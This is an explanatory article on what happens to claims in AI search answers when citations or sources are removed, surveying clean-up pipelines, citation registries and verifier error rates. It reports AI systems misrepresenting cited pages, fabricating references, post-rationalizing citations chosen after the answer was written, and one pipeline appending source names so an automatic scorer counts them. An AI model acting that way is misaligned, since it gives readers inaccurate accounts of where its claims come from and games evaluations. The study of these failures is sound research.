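# Claims that remain in AI answers after their citations or sources are removed

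## What is left when a source is removed from a finished answer

AI search assistants and chatbots often answer a question by looking up documents and writing an answer that cites them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, do this, as do ChatGPT and Claude when they search the web. A *source* is any document or passage the model receives or finds before or while it writes. A *claim* is one checkable factual statement, and a sentence may hold several. A *citation marker*, such as a bracketed number or a link, ties a claim to a source. A source *supports* a claim if someone who read the source would accept that the claim follows from it.

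*Removal* is when a program, an editor or a user takes out a citation marker or a source after the model has finished writing. It can leave every sentence of the answer unchanged. *Remaining claims* are those that stay in the text after losing a citation or source that supported them. Some have no other source, and readers can't tell which ones from the wording.

### How an answer with citations comes about

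An AI answer with sources usually starts with retrieval. In Google's search feature for developers who use its Gemini models, the model decides whether a search would help, writes the queries, reads the results and composes a reply. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. The answers cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of the pages that the searches returned. Answers also draw on *model memory*, which is what the model learned in training, and nothing in the prose distinguishes this from what the model retrieved.

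AI systems differ in when they retrieve sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that use outside sources, 58% retrieve them before writing, 18% write first and look for sources afterwards, and 4% retrieve during the writing. In the other 20%, the user supplies the documents. Most of the studies allow several citations for one claim, which matters when only one of them is later removed.

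OpenAI advises developers to give each citable unit, whether a document, a paragraph or a range of lines, a stable identifier. The model writes the identifier between special characters, and a program then turns these markers into links or removes them before display. Google keeps citations separate from the text. In its example, a separate record links characters 0 to 56 of the answer, the first sentence, which states that Spain won Euro 2024, to an Al Jazeera page. A program can delete this record without changing the sentence, which is the technical reason claims can so easily remain after their citations are removed.

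Many systems add a *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether a source supports a claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial one (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved sources). It treats each sentence as one claim and counts partial support as none. Given two short texts about the film *Titanic*, it attaches no citation to the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", although Winslet did star in it. A shallower check, the first layer in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), tests only whether a claim has a marker, whether the document exists and whether it is on the right topic. Later layers test whether the document supports the claim. In *VeriCite* (2025), a research pipeline, a model writes a first answer with markers, checks whether each passage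 provides useful evidence, and then writes the final answer from the statements and their references. The verifier in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) marked 3,014 of 7,926 claims as eligible for repair.

The last step is display. OpenAI requires developers who show its web search results to make the citations visible and clickable. For most readers, these links are the only trace of the earlier steps.

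### A bridge with four sources

In an invented example, a user asks about a bridge, and the system finds four sources. S1 and S2 each give the year it opened. S3 gives its 2024 traffic, 40,000 vehicles a day. S4 gives its 2019 traffic, 32,000 vehicles a day, and its design limit of 45,000. The model writes five claims, and a later step removes S3.

| | Claim in the answer | Markers before | Markers after S3 goes |
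|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The bridge opened in 1931 | [S1][S2] | [S1][S2] |
| C2 | It carries 40,000 vehicles a day | [S3] | none |
| C3 | Traffic is up 25% since 2019 | [S3][S4] | [S4] |
| C4 | It is therefore at 89% of its design limit | none | none |
| C5 | It is painted green | none | none |

C1 is untouched. C2 now stands bare, and a careful reader might at least notice that a precise figure has no reference.

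C3 is more misleading because it still has a marker, so it looks sound and would pass a program that only counts markers. But S4 contains only the 2019 figure, and nobody can calculate a 25% rise from the starting figure alone. The two sources supported C3 only together. Some evaluations allow for this. The instructions in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), for example, have a model judge a statement both against all the documents combined and against each document separately.

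C4 looks the same as before because it never had a marker, but its 89% comes from dividing S3's 40,000 by S4's 45,000. C5 also looks the same, and removing S3 did not affect its support because the model wrote it from memory. The reader sees no markers on C2, C4 or C5 and cannot tell that only C2 and C4 depended on S3.

### Why a source goes, and what that implies about the claim

How far anyone should still trust the 40,000 in C2 depends on the reason for the removal.

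The marker may have pointed to a source that does not exist. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that rejects any citation whose identifier is missing from the evidence gathered in the session. If S3 never existed, it never supported C2, and the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps from memory or from a page that the model read but did not cite. The figure could still be right or wrong. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) distinguishes real papers with wrong details, entries that mix real and invented details, and works that do not exist, and argues that these call for different responses. If S3 is a real traffic report listed under the wrong author, it still supports C2 and only the reference needs correcting.

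A real source that fails to support the claim appears to be a much more common problem than an invented one. Amani and colleagues classed only 1% to 2% of cited web addresses as hallucinated. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited and judged that 30.6% misrepresented the page. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations of existing biomedical papers and studies and found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in part and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. Partial support was the largest group in *OpenBioRQ*, but Seo and colleagues found few such cases, with most citations either fully supported or fully fabricated. They used different rubrics on different material, so the true share of partial cases is uncertain. That share matters because deleting a partly supporting source also deletes good evidence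 for the part of the sentence it supports.

Removing a source that does not support its claim takes away only the appearance of support. A deleted citation is weak evidence that the claim beside it is false. The claim may still be true, and another source may support it, or the check that rejected the citation may be wrong. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted 264 legal references from 50 court judgments, and a filter removed 36 of them as hallucinated. Seven of the 36 were valid. The filter was still worthwhile, since it caught 29 of the 31 hallucinated references.

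A source may be removed because a rule or the terms of a permission forbid citing it. Developers already give models some material to read but not cite. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model not to cite items that lack a citation marker, as "they are not meant to be cited". Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to Claude's equivalent feature, describes title and context fields that the model receives but cannot cite from. A licence or confidentiality rule applied after the answer is written would have a similar effect. S3 would support C2 as well as before, and the evidence for the 40,000 would be no weaker, but the reader would be unable to check it.

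A user may also choose to delete a source. The deletion is a reason to doubt C2 if the user knows that S3's traffic counter was faulty, but not if they just dislike the website. A system can't distinguish these cases unless it records why the user deleted the source.

Retraction is a different case because the source did support the claim before its publisher withdrew it. The withdrawal is a reason to doubt the claim itself, at least where the claim rests on the part that failed. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) assumes that Wikipedia's editors typically respond by either removing the citation or noting the retraction in the text. The study counts a citation as removed once it is gone from both the article and its reference list. An editor who deletes the reference but keeps the sentence has corrected the article by that definition, even though the finding from the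 retracted paper is still there and readers have lost the only clue that could lead them to the retraction.

### True, supported, cited, drawn from the source

The reasons for removing a source have such different consequences because a claim has four properties that people easily confuse: it can be true, a source can support it, it can carry a citation, and the model can have drawn it from the cited source. Any of the first three can hold without the others, and readers cannot tell from the finished text whether the fourth holds.

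AI answers are often correct without being fully supported by the pages they cite. Oumi, a start-up that builds verifiers, tested AI Overviews on a set of difficult factual questions and found that about 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, but as fully supported only if the cited pages backed every claim in it. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with the newer Gemini 3.

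Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found something similar for health in *Does the Citation Matter?*. They put 3,611 medical questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. The share of supported statements in an AI overview was unrelated to its accuracy, as measured by physicians' criteria, and overviews without sources scored about as well as the rest.

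Amani and colleagues found that support is related to factuality when they scored individual claims, instead of whole answers, on a scale up to 5. On ChatGPT, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, claims supported only by a retrieved but uncited page averaged 3.33, and claims for which they found no support in any retrieved page averaged 2.84. This is compatible with the health study's result, because 89% of the accuracy points lost in that study reflected missing content, not stated errors. Its score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular unsupported sentence is false. The claim-level comparison is more useful for judging a single remaining claim, and it suggests that a claim with no support anywhere deserves more suspicion than one that has only lost its citation marker.

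Amani and colleagues also found that on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of all claims had their support in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. C4 in the bridge example is a milder case of support without a citation. It has no marker of its own before the removal, but S3 and S4 together support it, and the answer cites those sources beside C2 and C3.

A clean-up step can also produce the reverse, a citation without support. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles. Its last stage repairs badly formatted citations and can add a source's name as a separate sentence at the end of the article so that the automatic scorer will count it. The stage does not check whether the source supports anything. Frequent citation does not indicate accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*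 (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its responses, and answered 93.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and answered 85.0% correctly.

The fourth property needs the most care. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separated two ideas that earlier work had run together. *Citation correctness* is whether the cited source supports the claim. *Citation faithfulness* is whether the citation reflects how the model arrived at the claim. Their formal definition of a faithful citation has three conditions:

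- the source is among the documents that the model retrieved;
- the source supports the statement;
- the source had a causal effect on the statement.

The second condition is correctness, so under their definition every faithful citation is also correct. It is more convenient to use "faithfulness" only for the third condition, the model's actual reliance on the source, because a model can rely on a document and still misreport it.

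Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then picked a document that agreed, which they call *post-rationalization*. The output is the same in either case, and the citation is correct. A post-rationalizing model might also cite a document that is only about Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" appears in it, and then the citation is wrong as well as unfaithful. Systems that write first and look for sources afterwards cannot cite faithfully in this sense, because the sentence was written without the source.

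Establishing faithfulness takes an experiment on the model, such as planting a claim's words in an unrelated document to see whether the model cites it. Comparing the answer with its sources is not enough. In 2024 Wallat and colleagues estimated from such a test that one model, Command R+, post-rationalized up to 57% of its citations, though *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) faulted how the test selected the answers it counted. The distinction itself has held up, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) builds on it to study how models produce citations internally.

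In the bridge example, what removing S3 can achieve depends on this distinction. If the model took the 40,000 from S3, an error in S3's figure is also an error in C2. If the model already had the figure in memory and cited S3 because it gave the same figure, the reader loses evidence when S3 is removed, but the figure stays in the model's memory. The model may well write 40,000 again when someone asks for a new answer without S3.

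## How existing systems remove citations, and what they do with the text

Most of the clean-up steps that developers have publicly described delete a bad citation but keep the sentence it was attached to. A few also delete the sentence or withhold the whole answer, and few notify the reader of any change. The descriptions come mainly from companies' own pages, code repositories and short system papers. These are good evidence of what the designers intended, but they don't reliably show how well the steps work.

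### Deleting the marker and keeping the sentence

Vaquill sells an AI assistant for lawyers. Vaquill's *Catching a Fabricated [N] Before It Reaches the Lawyer* describes a program that checks each finished answer before the lawyer sees it. The program counts the retrieved sources and deletes any citation marker with a number above that count. If the model had five sources, the program deletes a marker for source 7, and it shortens a marker for sources 2 and 7 to source 2 alone. It leaves all other numbers unchanged, because the company wants a step that cannot delete a valid citation by mistake. An earlier step tries to match each claim to the right source and correct the number.

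The program also deletes the space before the marker and any empty parentheses, and keeps neighbouring words from running together, so the sentence reads as if it never had a citation.

This check is easy to run and reliable, but it covers only a small part of the problem. A marker that points to a real source passes even if the source does not support the sentence, and this seems to be far more common than an invented citation. Vaquill leaves such cases to a separate claim-by-claim check, which flags or removes the claims that fail, according to its product guide.

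Vaquill treats quotations in a similar way. Readers take a block quotation to be a source's exact words, so the program searches the combined text of the sources for each one, allowing for small differences in formatting. It skips very short fragments and the model's own note boxes. If it finds no match, it removes the quotation formatting and leaves the words as ordinary prose. Vaquill explains that "the claim can remain in the answer" without the authority of a direct quotation. Readers are no longer told that the words are a direct quotation, but if the model invented a court's reasoning, the invention remains and now looks like the assistant's own summary of the law. Because the program searches the combined text, it also accepts a genuine quotation that the answer attributes to the wrong source.

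Kibana, Elastic's open-source program for searching and charting data, also leaves the sentence unchanged when it removes a citation. It includes an AI assistant for security analysts, which produces citations when it uses its tools. Elastic displays these as small raised numbers that open the data behind them. Sometimes the model cites something that does not exist. Until April 2025, the assistant hid these references on the user's screen but left them in the saved conversation. KDKHD (2025), in *[Security solution] [Ai Assistant] Citations improvement*, changed the code to delete them before saving the answer, and Elastic merged the change as pull request 215635. KDKHD describes no change to the sentence and no notice to the user.

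The change keeps invented references out of later uses of the saved text. Unless Elastic keeps the raw output elsewhere, it also removes the hidden references that would have shown later reviewers where the model had made something up. A clean-up step can also easily miss a copy of the text. During the review of the change, a colleague ran KDKHD's test, which told the assistant to append a fake reference to its answer, and found the reference in the conversation's title. KDKHD left it there because no real user would write such a prompt.

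ServiceNow's *Citations in AI agents* (2026), a help page from a maker of business software, states that users will not see invalid or malformed web addresses. In *Hallucinated grounding references*, a thread on Google's developer forum, developers who build on Gemini complain of citation numbers with no matching source. One developer's workaround was to send the answer back to Gemini and ask it to remove the numbers, which seemed to work. This is riskier than removing them with a program that matches text, because a model that writes out the whole answer again may also change its wording.

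An attribution can also be part of the sentence's wording. In *Deterministic Citations and CI Gates for Atom Drift*, Gladding (2026) reports that the writing system at his company, Glad Labs, sometimes invented phrases such as "According to Ai Insights". A program now deletes such a phrase if it cannot match it to the research material, but keeps the claim. If C2 in the bridge example had read "According to the city's traffic report, the bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day", deleting the phrase would leave "The bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day". The new sentence is more assertive because only the deleted words attributed the figure to a source.

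### Deleting the sentence, or withholding the answer

Vaquill itself follows a stricter rule when its assistant fills in a table with facts from documents. According to the company's *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model*, the model must quote a passage for each answer, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the cited passage. The program drops citations that fail, and if none remain, the cell changes to "not found". The company argues that a confident claim beside an emptied citation list is "strictly worse than showing nothing", because readers infer support from the confidence.

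That argument seems to apply equally to a sentence in a chat answer that has lost its only citation marker, but Vaquill's display program would leave that sentence in place. The difference may be practical, because a table cell holds one answer and can be blanked without affecting its neighbours, whereas deleting a sentence from a paragraph can leave the next one without a subject. Even in tables, deletion can remove correct answers. When Vaquill blanked every cell that had a failed citation, it lost roughly 10% to 12% of its cells in live use, and those answers were correct. It now keeps a cell if at least one citation survives and the answer's wording contains no failed quotation.

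Syracuse University's *SYR-RAG* (2026), a system for questions about the university's research, deletes text more readily. It deletes every line that refers to a paper outside the retrieved set, removing the claim along with the citation. A well-supported claim is therefore lost if it shares a line with a citation to an invented paper. The system also checks people's names, and if verification fails, it rebuilds the answer from the retrieved documents.

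The system in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) edits both the text and the citations. It writes fact-checking articles of 250 to 450 words from a claim, a verdict and a set of evidence articles. A language model instructed to act as a strict editor then checks the draft sentence by sentence. If the cited evidence does not support a sentence, the editor rewrites the sentence, replaces the citation or removes the sentence. But the editor runs only when the draft has fewer than three citations, fewer than two distinct sources, or a substantial factual sentence with no citation. A draft with a citation in every sentence can therefore skip the editor even if none of the citations supports its sentence.

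An auditor then works on the citations alone. It relies on a model trained for natural language inference, which means judging whether one text follows from another. The auditor has three passes:

- It removes every citation whose address is not among the evidence articles.
- For each factual sentence without a citation, it takes the three most similar passages and attaches one if the model scores it above 0.5 for support.
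- In sentences with several citations, it drops one if the others still support the sentence and the score moves by no more than 0.05.

None of these passes edits a sentence, and the editor does not run again after them. If the auditor deletes an invented address and finds no replacement, the sentence stays in the text without a citation. If a sentence's only citation is a real article that does not support it, the citation stays too, because the first pass checks only the address and the third checks only sentences with several sources.

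On the contest's 1,158 test claims, the system scored 0.339 for citation recall, which measures how often a sentence's cited sources, taken together, support it. The contest's baseline scored 0.240. By this automatic measure, about two thirds of the system's cited sentences lacked support. The measure covers only sentences with a citation, so a sentence that loses its last citation is no longer counted.

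Some systems release or withhold the answer as a whole. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* describes a photonics research assistant that checks the draft's citations against a closed table of the session's evidence, which has an identifier for each document and passage. The assistant rejects citations that have no entry in the table, lists the supporting passages for each claim, and then either releases the answer or abstains. If a check fails, it may go back once before abstaining.

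Abstaining is the surest way to leave no unsupported claims behind, but it also removes the supported ones. The assistant declined to answer 28.3% of 60 test questions because of a threshold on the model's confidence, so that figure does not count answers withheld over citations. The table also controls citations more tightly than it controls claims. The prompt for the final answer lets the model use the supplied context and "your own expertise", so a claim can still come from the model's memory, and the step that links claims to passages has to catch it.

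*CiteGuard-RAG* (2026) likewise accepts an answer, has the model rewrite it once, or refuses. It counts a sentence as supported if the citation points to a retrieved passage and the sentence is similar enough to that passage in wording or meaning. The threshold for shared wording is set at only 0.10 so that accurate paraphrases pass, but a sentence with one wrong figure might easily pass too.

Wenzel (2026), in *Deterministic, Model-Independent Grounding-Integrity Mechanisms for Retrieval-Augmented and Agentic Language-Model Systems*, uses the two kinds of response in sequence, in a guard named for its steps: detect, bounce and strip. A program detects a citation that leads to no source, sends the draft back, and strips the citation if it is still there. Grouped citations get what Wenzel calls "compound-citation surgery", which corresponds to Vaquill's trimming. The paper is a defensive publication,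 which inventors issue to stop others from patenting an idea. It describes the design and an implementation in a document-review program called RAGchat, but does not test how well the design works.

Wenzel's design stands out because it shows people when a citation has been removed. Revision 1.2 of the paper includes a notice when the guard strips a citation, and "tombstones" for removed citations so that a reviewer can see the loss. Vaquill shows the corrected text in its chat window without marking it as unverified, and adds that mark only in email and similar channels. Two other legal assistants keep doubtful citations visible. LexisNexis (2025) says that it flags citations it cannot link so that a person can check them. *Document review & citations, end to end* explains that LQ.AI does not store a citation that fails every check, and that the screen displays "unverified" when the record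 is missing.

### Fixing the link while the model writes

Much of this clean-up is necessary only because the model writes the references itself. A program can do this instead by keeping a *citation registry*, a list of sources with fixed identifiers, while the model works. The model refers to entries in the list, and the program prints the titles and addresses from its records.

*PaperClaw* (2026), a system that writes research papers, builds its bibliography from open scholarly indexes. It looks up every entry by identifier in one index and by title in another, and labels it as verified, mismatched, not found or unknown. A registry also helps when several models share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines a research agent in which each research note has its own source numbering, so the same number can stand for different sources in different notes. A common registry lists every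 verified address once.

Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, measured the effect of a registry by comparing two versions of a system at the research organisation FirstPrinciples that writes long physics reports. The language model wrote the list of references in the older version, and a program called CitationRegistry compiled it in the newer one. Each version produced 46 reports.

| | Model writes the references | Registry compiles them |
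|---|---|---|
| References with a fault | 12 of 725 (1.7%) | 2 of 907 (0.2%) |
| Of these, entirely fabricated | 2 | 0 |
| Claim–citation pairs that the source contradicts | 65 of 3,293 (2.0%) | 86 of 4,611 (1.9%) |

The registry nearly eliminated faulty references and barely changed the rate of contradictions. Each version ran only once, so small differences mean little, but the design would lead one to expect this pattern. A registry entry shows that a paper exists and that its details are right. It doesn't show that the paper supports the sentence that cites it, and Sadeghi and Khajavi found real, relevant papers that supported only a narrower statement than the report made.

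When a registry has no entry that fits, *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific manuscripts, puts a visible placeholder where the citation should be. This rule eliminated fabricated citations in the system's benchmark on real papers. The author sees the gap while drafting, before anyone relies on the sentence.

Anthropic's Citations feature, which developers can switch on for Claude, fixes the link at the level of the passage. It works in these steps:

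1. The developer supplies documents, and the system splits them into sentences or keeps the developer's own divisions.
2. Claude writes its answer and, in a standard format, indicates which pieces of which document it is citing.
3. A program converts these indications into locations, such as a page number or a range of characters, and copies the cited words out of the document.
4. The developer receives the answer in blocks of text, each with a list of its citations.

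Because the program copies the cited words from the document, the model cannot misquote them in the citation. In a May 2026 version of its guide, Anthropic wrote that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November 2026 version omits that sentence, although the mechanism is the same. In the newer version, Anthropic warns developers who extract data field by field to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because it guarantees neither.

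A valid pointer shows only that the cited passage exists, which a program can check. The passage may not support the claim beside it. For example, Claude could cite an accurate sentence about 2019 traffic for a claim about 2024. A valid pointer also doesn't establish citation faithfulness. Anthropic's (2025) announcement of the feature described references to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses", but the steps above show only which passage Claude pointed to, and post-rationalization could produce the same pointer.

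These designs therefore prevent invented sources, which are one reason for removing citations. Citations may still be removed for other reasons, but the stored link lets a program find every block of text that cited the source. In the bridge example, a search for S3 would find C2 and C3 but miss C4, which has no citation.

### When one of two sources goes

Removing a citation is hardest to notice when only one source is cut from a joint citation, as the bridge example shows. Suppose the model invented S3, so the sources contain no traffic count for 2024. C2 (the 2024 traffic) cites S3, C3 (the 25% rise) cites S3 and S4, and C4 (89% of the design limit) cites nothing. If each claim is on its own line or in its own table cell, the published rules would treat them as follows.

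| Clean-up step | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaquill, chat answers | stays, no marker | stays, cites S4 | stays |
| Vaquill, table cells | "not found" | stays, cites S4 | "not found" |
| Auditor of Hasan and colleagues | stays, no marker | stays, cites S4 | stays |
| Syracuse University | deleted | deleted | stays |

C3 survives with a citation under three of the four rules, including the table-cell rule that blanks C2. A reader who follows the link to S4 may not notice anything wrong, because it leads to a real page about the right bridge, with a traffic figure for the year mentioned in the sentence. Only Syracuse's rule deletes C3, but it leaves C4, which includes a percentage calculated from the deleted figure.

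The auditor of Hasan and colleagues has a test that could catch this problem, but runs it only when considering whether to drop a citation as redundant. The test checks whether the remaining sources still support the sentence. S4 alone does not support a 25% rise, so a reliable test would stop the auditor from dropping S3 as redundant. However, the auditor removes invented addresses in a different pass, without this test, and then searches for replacements only for sentences that have no citation left. C3 still has one, so the auditor does not search for a replacement. Running the test after every removal would catch such cases, as far as the model can judge a claim that depends on arithmetic.

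Deleting every sentence that loses one of its sources would remove too much, as Vaquill found with its table cells. For example, S1 and S2 each support C1, the year the bridge opened. If S2 were removed, C1 would have one of its two markers left, just like C3, but S1 would still fully support it.

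## Checking whether the citation deserved to be removed

All of these clean-up steps rely on a check that can be wrong. If the check rejects a sound citation, the claim loses a source that supports it, and whoever handles the answer next may delete or rewrite a sentence that needed no change. How far to trust a removal depends on how often citations are faulty and how often the checks misjudge them.

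### How often citations fail

Published failure rates for citations range from about 1% to more than 40%, partly because researchers count different things. Some count links that do not open, some count real pages that do not support the claim, and some count claims with no citation.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models and research agents gave in response to 100 research questions. They counted a link as broken if the server returned an error or the connection failed. They classed a broken link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page, since a copy would show that the page had once existed. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were broken, and 3.0% to 13.3% of all links were classed as hallucinated.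 Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates of both in its deep research mode, in which a model searches repeatedly and writes a long report. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their hallucination rates are well above the 1% to 2% that Amani and colleagues found in their chatbot conversations.

If a cited page once existed, a broken link is a reason to repair the citation rather than remove it. About two thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's Deep Research pointed to pages with archived copies, which may still support the claims. By contrast, none of the broken links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy.

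Cited pages that don't support the claim are more common than broken links. In the largest study, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 specialist question-and-answer sites on Stack Exchange to ten models from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page on a scale of one to five, counting a one or two as a failure. The overall failure rate was 30.6%, and rates ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. On samples of 200, GPT-4o mini's scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

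Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because most of the missing pages were on forums and similar sites, which they consider most likely to be problematic. That argument is stronger for the rate of unsuitable sources than for the rate of sentences that misrepresent their source, because in their data the models that drew on less suitable sources tended to represent them more faithfully. The true rate of misrepresentation could therefore be above or below 30.6%.

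Google's AI Overviews appear to do better, at least by one widely reported figure. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. They split the overviews that appeared into 98,020 single claims, compared these with the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. Petrova (2026) reported the figure as one in nine for the news site PsyPost that November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

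The original paper divides the headline's 11.0% into two groups. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. For another 7.0%, the researchers' program found nothing about the claim in the text it could retrieve. Some of those pages may contain the evidence in a part the program failed to load, such as a table or a section that opens on a click. Only the 4.1% are clear cases of an overview misreporting its source.

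Agnoli and colleagues studied the same product and judged that the cited pages did not adequately support around half of the medical statements that cited them, several times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. The two studies used different questions and verifiers, and collected their data in different months. The unit of counting also affects the rate. If a source supports only three of the four claims in a sentence, the failure rate is 25% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by sentence. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit, and a rate from one system is weak evidence about the citations in another.

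Claims with no citation are a separate category, and a claim that remains in an answer joins it when its last citation is removed. About 7% of the responses that Seo and colleagues collected had no citations, and about a fifth of the statements in Google's medical overviews were factual but uncited.

### Real sources that look invented

A program can check whether a source exists only by looking it up in a list, such as a library catalogue, a web archive or an index of court decisions. A real source that is missing from the list looks the same as an invented one.

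*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this error can be. Ovcharov asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the statute articles they cited in an index of articles cited by Ukrainian courts. The index was built from about 467,000 citation records, and 15% to 21% of the models' references were missing from it. Anyone who trusted the index would have concluded that the models invented about one reference in six. Ten weeks later, a new version of the index drew on 331 million records from the same court register. When Ovcharov rechecked the answers against it, only 0.1% to 1.1% of the references were missing.

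He also examined individual references from a fifth system, his company's legal assistant LEX Chat. The smaller index lacked 54 distinct articles that the assistant had cited, and a separate register of legislation showed that all 54 were real. One answer about customs offences had cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which form the chapter on that subject, but the index contained none of them.

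The reason is a matter of probability. Suppose a crawler collects each citation record with probability *p*, and courts have cited an article *k* times. The article enters the index if the crawler collects at least one of those records, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the crawler collects one record in a thousand, an article with 5,000 citations has a 99% chance of entering the index, while one with 100 citations has less than a 10% chance. Ovcharov used the formula behind these probabilities to simulate a small index from the large one. The simulated scores differed from the real ones by only 0.018 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the formula contains no information about the language models.

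A sparse index mostly flags sources that few people cite. A clean-up step that relies on one will remove citations from specialised claims and keep them on familiar ones, although readers probably need sources more for the specialised claims.

Ovcharov now concludes that the 54 false alarms carry no information about invention, because the flags were always wrong. An earlier version of the paper had treated them as the mark of a cautious detector that flags too much but misses nothing. The large index was more useful. It flagged four of 1,108 distinct references, and two of the four were clearly invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. The third was a real article that no court in the index had cited. He could not classify the fourth, which may be a repealed article. If it is, the source did exist, but the claim may describe old law.

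A lookup can fail because a program misread the citation, just as it can when the index lacks the work. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work, and called them phantoms. İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The first audit had extracted the references from PDF files, a process that often loses the spaces between words. When a publication's permanent identifier ran into the words after it, the lookup failed. Of 154 supposedly broken identifiers, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. The audit covered research papers, but programs that check AI answers use similar lookups.

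The new audit read the references from the files in which the papers' authors had written them. Of the 939 phantoms, 652 were real works that a program could find automatically, and 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably pieces of tables and captions. None of the 939 was a fabrication. Across all 50 papers, İlter found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first program had extracted no references.

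Even the improved program detected fabrications poorly on its own. It reported 49 references as missing or as carrying another work's identifier, but only five of them were fabricated. The other eight fabrications combined real and invented details, so they looked like slightly misquoted real works. One gave the correct identifier of a well-known paper with an invented list of authors and a longer title, so the reference would pass a check of the identifier alone. İlter settled the doubtful cases by hand with help from Claude, and no second person checked the verdicts independently.

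İlter's remedy is to record a failed lookup as "not checked" rather than "not found". The distinction matters for web links too, since many sites block automated visitors. In a larger test by Rao and colleagues, with 168,021 links from three models, 7% to 17% of the links were blocked, mostly by academic publishers. When the researchers opened a sample in a real browser, 99.7% worked. Reddit also blocks many automated checks, and counting every Reddit link as broken would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%. A clean-up program that deletes every link it cannot open would therefore remove many citations to scientific journals.

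Rao and colleagues released a link checker, urlhealth, that labels unclear results separately. In their tests, roughly 10% to 20% of links got this label, and 89% of a sample of those links were live or merely blocked. They call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but gaps in the Wayback Machine's coverage may inflate them, because their definition counts a real page as hallucinated if it went offline before the Wayback Machine copied it.

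The legal filter in *From Judgments to Issues* has an easier task because it compares the model's references with the text of a single court judgment, which contains everything the judgment cites. The filter first looks for the same wording, then for the same standard identifier, and finally for the same number with the right year within 100 characters.

The filter removed 3% of all valid references, which is the error rate to use when deciding whether to run it. But seven of its 36 removals, or 19%, were mistakes, and that rate is more relevant when checking a reference it has already removed.

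The study uses "hallucinated" for both references that do not appear in the judgment and phrases that the model wrongly labelled as legal principles. Twelve of the 29 correct removals were phrases that the model had not invented. They appeared in the judgment but were not recognised principles, so the filter was right to remove them under its rules. The filter missed two invented references that happened to match a number and year in the judgment but named the wrong court.

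### Supported claims that fail the check

Verifiers make more mistakes when checking whether a source supports a claim than when checking whether the source exists. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, used two verifiers on 2,000 claims because a single one was too unreliable. One of them, MiniCheck, has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on a standard test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

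A verifier that is 77% accurate can still be wrong in most of its rejections. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims and gets 77.4% of each group right. The table treats two of the failure rates above as the true rates.

| Claims that really lack support | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (11.0%) | 85 | 201 | 70% |
| 306 (30.6%) | 237 | 157 | 40% |

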